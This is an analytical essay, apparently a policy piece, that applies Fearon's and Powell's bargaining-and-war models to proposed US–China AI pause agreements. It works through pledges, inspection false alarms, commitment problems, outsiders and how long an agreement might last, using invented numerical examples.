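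Smaller companies have a different complaint, which is that large laboratories can absorb fixed costs that they can't. David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture" for this reason. If audits cost $50 million a year, they would consume 0.25 per cent of the revenue of a company with sales of $20 billion, but half the revenue of one with sales of $100 million. AI Central adds that if the White House Accord becomes law, its signatories will in effect have written the rules and complied with them in advance. A high threshold would exempt most small companies, but Ya Libnan notes that safety advocates also worry about smaller models, especially those that users can download and modify.

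Developers outside the agreement could also benefit. Amodei rejects a full pause partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. Lifland agrees that the American lead over China is far too short for the years of slowdown he thinks necessary. He would still pause AI research now to show China that the United States was serious about negotiating, and resume slowly only if the talks failed. If China is 6 to 12 months behind and doesn't slow down, an American pause would have to be shorter than that for the United States to stay ahead.

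An agreement could return the deposits and end the restrictions once an outsider came within, say, three months of the leading member. Members would then have a reason to exaggerate the outsider's progress, so a neutral panel should decide whether that point has been reached. Anthropic's revised policy has a similar exit for when competitors are close, but Anthropic itself decides when it applies.

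## When is no pledge large enough?

The penalties described so far work because the gain from a breach is limited. In the running example, a company that promised a laboratory 5,000 chips gets 100 by keeping them, 60 by supplying them and 40 without a deal. A pledge worth about 53 is enough to deter it from cheating. Suppose instead that the chips would let the company finish a training run that puts it ahead of every rival for years, so keeping them is worth 1,000. Inspectors still catch 80 per cent of breaches and wrongly accuse 5 per cent of honest companies.

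To deter the company, a pledge K now has to satisfy 0.75K ≥ 1,000 − 60, so it must be worth at least about 1,253. But an honest company still gains only 20 from the deal, so the risk of a false alarm stops it from pledging more than 400, and no pledge meets both conditions. With these inspectors, the deal becomes impossible once a breach is worth more than 360. Perfect inspectors would remove the upper limit, but the company would still need to own something worth more than 940 that it could afford to tie up.

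The prospect of future deals doesn't fill the gap. The company would have to give the next round a weight of at least 940/960, or about 0.98, compared with 0.67 before. If it values money six months from now at 95 per cent of money today, its weight is below that threshold even if it is certain that the laboratory will still be there.

### What a lasting lead does to penalties

The expected payoff from a breach can reach 1,000 even when a lasting lead is unlikely. If a company thinks cheating has a 10 per cent chance of producing a lead worth 9,100, and will otherwise bring in 100, its expected payoff is 1,000. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog quotes the team's estimate that a secret Chinese project in its *AI 2040* scenario would have less than a 10 per cent chance of victory. The team concludes that such a project would not be worth starting, but that also depends on how much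 victory would be worth. The commenter adds that China would gain from slowing the United States even if its own project failed.

A lasting lead also weakens the penalties. The figure of 0.98 assumes that a company that cheats gets only 40 in every later round. If its lead brings it 60 or more a round without the laboratory, it is no worse off for losing the laboratory, and no amount of patience will make it keep its promise. It may also become strong enough to prevent its pledge from being forfeited. If only 20 per cent of breaches led to forfeiture, the pledge would have to be worth about 6,270.

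### Bargains that a rising power will not keep

War destroys part of what the two sides are fighting over, so some peaceful division would usually leave both better off. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why rational leaders still fail to agree on one. Two of his answers are that states have reason to bluff about their strength, and that both states may prefer a bargain to war even though one of them will later have reason to break it, which is called the commitment problem. In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) restates Fearon's model and gives a general condition under which bargaining breaks down.

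In a version with invented numbers, two states share a territory worth 1 a round. A war would destroy a fifth of its value, and the winner would keep the rest for good. The weaker state has a 30 per cent chance of winning now, but because it is growing, its chance will be 70 per cent from the next round. If they fight now, the stronger state would get an average of 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 a round and the weaker one 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. Both would do better than this under a permanent split that gave the stronger state 70 per cent of the territory and the weaker one 30 per cent.

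But the growing state can't credibly promise to accept 30 per cent for ever. From the next round it could get 0.56 by fighting, so it would demand at least that much and leave the declining state with at most 0.44. If the declining state gives the next round a weight of 0.9, waiting is worth at most 0.50 a round on average, even if it keeps the whole territory in the first round. War now is worth 0.56 to the declining state, so it attacks, although its rival has not yet broken any promise.

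More generally, let M be what the rising side can secure on its own now, M′ what it will be able to secure in the next period, N what the other side can secure now, and B everything there is to divide. If w is the weight on the next period, bargaining breaks down when

wM′ − M > B − (M + N).

The left side is how much power shifts in one period, and the right side is what the two parties save by not fighting. In the example, the shift is 0.9 × 0.56 − 0.24, or about 0.26, which is larger than the saving of 0.20.

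A pledge could in theory hold the rising state to its 30 per cent. It would have to be worth more to that state than everything the state could gain by demanding more in later rounds, and the holder would have to stop the state from taking it back, even though the state would by then be the stronger of the two.

Better verification doesn't solve the problem, because neither state in this model is hiding anything. It could also make matters worse. Powell points out that in 1939 Britain became more certain that it was dealing with an adversary it was unwilling to satisfy, and war followed. An AI agreement could collapse in a similar way if inspectors showed that a rival was about to pull ahead.

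### Faster research and cheaper training

AI-assisted research could shift power towards whoever is already ahead. If it doubled a leader's pace and left a follower's unchanged, a six-month lead would grow to 18 months within a year, measured at the old pace. The leader might promise today to stop at that point and share its results, but by then it would have less to fear from the follower. A follower that foresees this may prefer to act while it still can. The essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to superintelligence and finds a significant risk of pre-emptive war.

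When training takes less compute, power shifts the other way, towards outsiders and secret projects with few chips. According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures Project calculates that a country would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage with the 1.5 per cent of chips that inspectors might miss. That estimate depends on the pace of algorithmic progress. If the compute needed to train a given model halved every year, 1.5 per cent of today's chips could do in about six years what all of them can do now. According to a reply in the online discussion of *AI 2040*, Plan A therefore also tries to slow algorithmic progress.

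If a university's computers eventually became powerful enough to train a dangerous model, inspectors could no longer find every machine capable of it, and custody of the large datacentres would no longer secure the agreement. Another participant in that discussion noted that the American and Chinese governments could then both run such a model in secret, even if each had staff inside the other's laboratories.

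### Does any division suit both sides?

Some critics doubt that both governments would prefer any bargain to racing, even one they could rely on. Dave Friedman argues that Plan A gives China access to algorithms and time to catch up, which are the terms Washington is least likely to accept. A deal that preserved a decisive American lead would look to Beijing like containment. NIPP (2026), an American security policy think tank, similarly argues that slowing everyone else down helps China, because China is behind in foundation models and advanced AI hardware.

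Whether both sides would accept a bargain depends on how dangerous each thinks a race would be and who it thinks would win. Suppose the prize is worth 100, and the American and Chinese governments both put the American chance of winning at 80 per cent and the risk of a catastrophe that leaves both with nothing at 10 per cent. Racing is then worth 72 to the United States and 18 to China, so both would accept any split that gives the United States between 72 and 82. If China instead puts its own chance at 40 per cent, racing is worth 36 to it. The two governments then need at least 108 in total, so no split of 100 satisfies both. If both also raise the risk of catastrophe to 30 per cent, the total they need falls to 84 and agreement is possible again.

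In Powell's models, there is always a division that both sides prefer to war, because war is costly and both sides know the odds. Governments facing an AI race may disagree about the odds. The critical essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* puts the American lead in AI models at perhaps eight months and doubts that Chinese leaders would see it as a threat to their country's future. China leads in batteries, industrial robots and electricity production. One of the plan's authors replied that if China caught up, the United States would have more reason to want a deal.

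Even if a bargain exists at first, the pause may undermine it. Under Plan A, dozens of companies around the world are meant to reach the frontier. In the example, suppose both governments again put the American chance at 80 per cent, but China would catch up during the pause. With a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe, China could then secure 45 by restarting the race, which would leave at most 55 for the United States. The United States can get 72 by racing now, so it refuses to pause.

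With a 30 per cent risk, racing now is worth only 56 to the United States, and a pause could leave it with up to 65, so it can accept a pause. But if safety research during the pause eliminated the risk, China could secure 50 by restarting, and the United States would again do better to race now. So the two governments may find it harder to agree on a pause if they expect it to make AI safe.

### How long an agreement might last

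The *AI 2040* website has a supplement called "Deal Decline". In a critique, Friedman reports that the plan's own analysis gives the agreement a roughly 48 per cent chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. Friedman also reports that individual authors give Plan A only a 3 to 15 per cent chance of happening at all.

A 48 per cent risk over ten years is about 6.3 per cent a year if it is the same every year. A party that cared equally about this year and next, but expected the deal to end with that annual probability, would give next year a weight of 0.94. That is below the 0.98 the running example requires, although an impaired agreement might still be worth something to its members.

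Astral Codex Ten compares Plan A with two earlier agreements. The START treaties limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for decades, but Russia suspended its participation in the last of them, New START, in 2023 during the war in Ukraine. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* notes that New START expired in February 2026. The United States stayed in the Iran nuclear deal for a much shorter time and left after a change of president.

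Approval by the US Senate would make an AI agreement harder to abandon, but would not guarantee that the United States stayed in it. The Senate approved the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 1972, and President George W. Bush withdrew from it in 2002. If each new president had a 20 per cent chance of leaving an agreement, there would be a 36 per cent chance of the United States leaving over two changes of president. Friedman wants domestic legislation that can survive such changes. He also points out that a president could not simply order American laboratories and datacentres into the scheme, because they are private property and Congress controls federal spending.

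A government may also break an agreement that serves its country. Powell models a ruling faction that is more likely to stay in power if it fights and wins than if it settles. To adapt the idea, suppose an AI agreement is worth 60 to a country and breaking it is worth 50. Its leaders have a 40 per cent chance of staying in office if they keep the agreement and an 80 per cent chance if they break it. If they count only the benefits they would enjoy in office, keeping the agreement is worth 24 to them and breaking it is worth 40. A hostage that belongs to the country may not deter them, because the loss would fall on others, as it fell on Tyr when the gods broke their promise to Fenrir.

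Leaders may also persuade themselves that they aren't breaking the agreement. *What Plan A Cannot Verify*, an essay drafted with the help of AI systems, describes the plan's appendix on how the agreement could fail. In many of the cases, the monitoring works, but regulators defer to the companies they supervise, or officials approve a risky system because they want it to succeed. In one, a leader decides it is time to go ahead and dares the rest of the world to stop him.

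### Countries and companies outside the agreement

Outsiders make an agreement less valuable to its members, who may give up their lead to an outsider. MIRI accepts, in an essay on countries that stay out of its proposed treaty, that one reckless project could undo every member's caution. Members could also hide forbidden research in a non-member country, and a few researchers who moved abroad could take much of the necessary knowledge with them. Companies in member countries would lobby against rules that their foreign competitors didn't have to follow.

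MIRI thinks a coalition could still work without every country if it included the United States, China and the main suppliers of chips and chip-making equipment. Outsiders' chips would wear out without being replaced. Members would ban imports of AI services from non-members, forbid their citizens from helping with banned research anywhere, and pay former AI developers to do safer work. In return for joining, a country would get access to the coalition's computing clusters for approved uses.

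These measures would be strongest against a country that depended on imported chips. MIRI expects a country with little compute would need many years of research to make up for the shortage with better algorithms. It also warns that the agreement becomes harder to enforce the longer governments wait, because algorithms and hardware keep improving.

Monitoring outsiders costs money too, and the founding members would have to pay for most of it. Powell describes how such costs can lead to war, because a state may prefer one attempt to eliminate a threat to paying indefinitely to deter it. If watching an outsider costs 10 a year and the watchers count each year's cost 0.9 times as much as the year before, the total cost is 100 in present value, so an attack with an expected cost of 80 would look cheaper.

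### Making a deal possible again

In the running example, a sufficient change in any one of these three quantities would allow a deal:

| Quantity | In the example | Needed for a deal |
|---|---|---|
| Company's payoff from keeping the chips | 1,000 | 360 or less |
| Company's payoff from supplying the chips | 60 | 100 or more |
| Rate of false alarms | 5 per cent | About 1.7 per cent or less |

A larger pledge alone would not be enough. Plan A would put more datacentres at stake every year, which helps deterrence keep up as the reward for cheating grows. But a larger pledge also raises an honest party's expected loss from false alarms. At a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, an honest company that pledges 1,253 loses 63 on average, three times what it gains from the deal. The pledge can grow only if the agreement also becomes more valuable or false alarms become rarer.

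Better evidence about people's intentions could reduce false alarms. The review *Plan A by AI 2040* quotes the scenario's claim that agreements would become more stable once human lie detection worked well, because anyone cheating would need an excuse to refuse a test. Such a test could show that today's leaders intend to comply, but not what their successors would do.

Sharing the gains makes compliance more valuable. In Plan A, both countries raise the permitted level of AI capability at the same time, and everyone gets access to the resulting models. This would deter a breach only if a party that cheated lost its access. But even with equal access, one economy may outgrow the other. In Astral Codex Ten's example, the American economy grows by 150 per cent a year and the Chinese by 100 per cent, so after ten years the ratio of the American economy to the Chinese is about nine times what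 it was at the start. Plan A would therefore confine AI-assisted growth to zones that all parties monitor. Sharing the methods behind the models is also risky, because a country that has learned them can keep using them after the deal ends.

Slower change can preserve a bargain. In the territorial example, if the rising state's chance of victory climbs from 30 to 70 per cent in four equal steps instead of one, waiting is worth up to 0.63 a round to the declining state, more than the 0.56 it would get from war. But a very patient declining state, one that puts a weight above about 0.94 on the next round, would still attack because it cares enough about the distant rounds in which it will be weak.

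The size of each concession also matters. Powell discusses another of Fearon's models, in which territory is itself a source of military strength. The states avoid war as long as small concessions change the military balance only slightly. But a mountain pass can give its new owner a sudden advantage. If war destroys a fifth of the value at stake, a jump of 25 percentage points in the chance of victory is enough to cause it. A research result that let its recipient automate the rest of its research could have a similar effect, even if every earlier exchange had been harmless.

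Slowing AI down also requires the agreement to last longer. One participant in the *AI 2040* discussion thinks tight limits on the supply of compute could by themselves gain 15 to 30 years in many scenarios. If the risk of collapse or serious impairment stayed at 6.3 per cent a year, an agreement would have only a 14 per cent chance of lasting 30 years intact. According to Astral Codex Ten, collapse is the main danger of going too slowly, which is why Plan A aims to use the time it gains within a decade or two.

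Agreeing early helps because nobody yet knows who will gain from the change. If the two states in the territorial example are evenly matched, and each is equally likely to be the one that grows, neither can do better by attacking now, because each can expect 0.4 a round from war and at least as much on average from waiting. Inspectors could also install locks on chips before the gain from removing them became large. But governments that agree early have seen less evidence of danger, and in the racing example a lower estimate of the risk made agreement harder. A state that signs early can also still leave once it finds that it is the one growing stronger.

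Planned renegotiation could give a state in that position a reason to stay. MIRI's draft lets the treaty's technical body change compute limits immediately when delay would be dangerous, and the change lasts 30 days unless the Council objects. The parties could similarly agree to revise each country's share of chips every two years. This wouldn't reassure a country that expected to lose ground at every revision. Revisions would help more if neither country could predict who would be ahead.

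The parties would also need a rule for what happens if the talks fail. New START ran for ten years and could be extended once by up to five more, after which it ended whether or not there was a replacement. If an AI agreement lapsed in the same way, the country readier to race could demand better terms as the deadline approached. If the old terms continued indefinitely, the country they favoured could refuse to negotiate. Extending the old terms for one more year while a neutral panel proposed new ones would weaken both tactics, though a country that expected to win a race could still reject the proposal.
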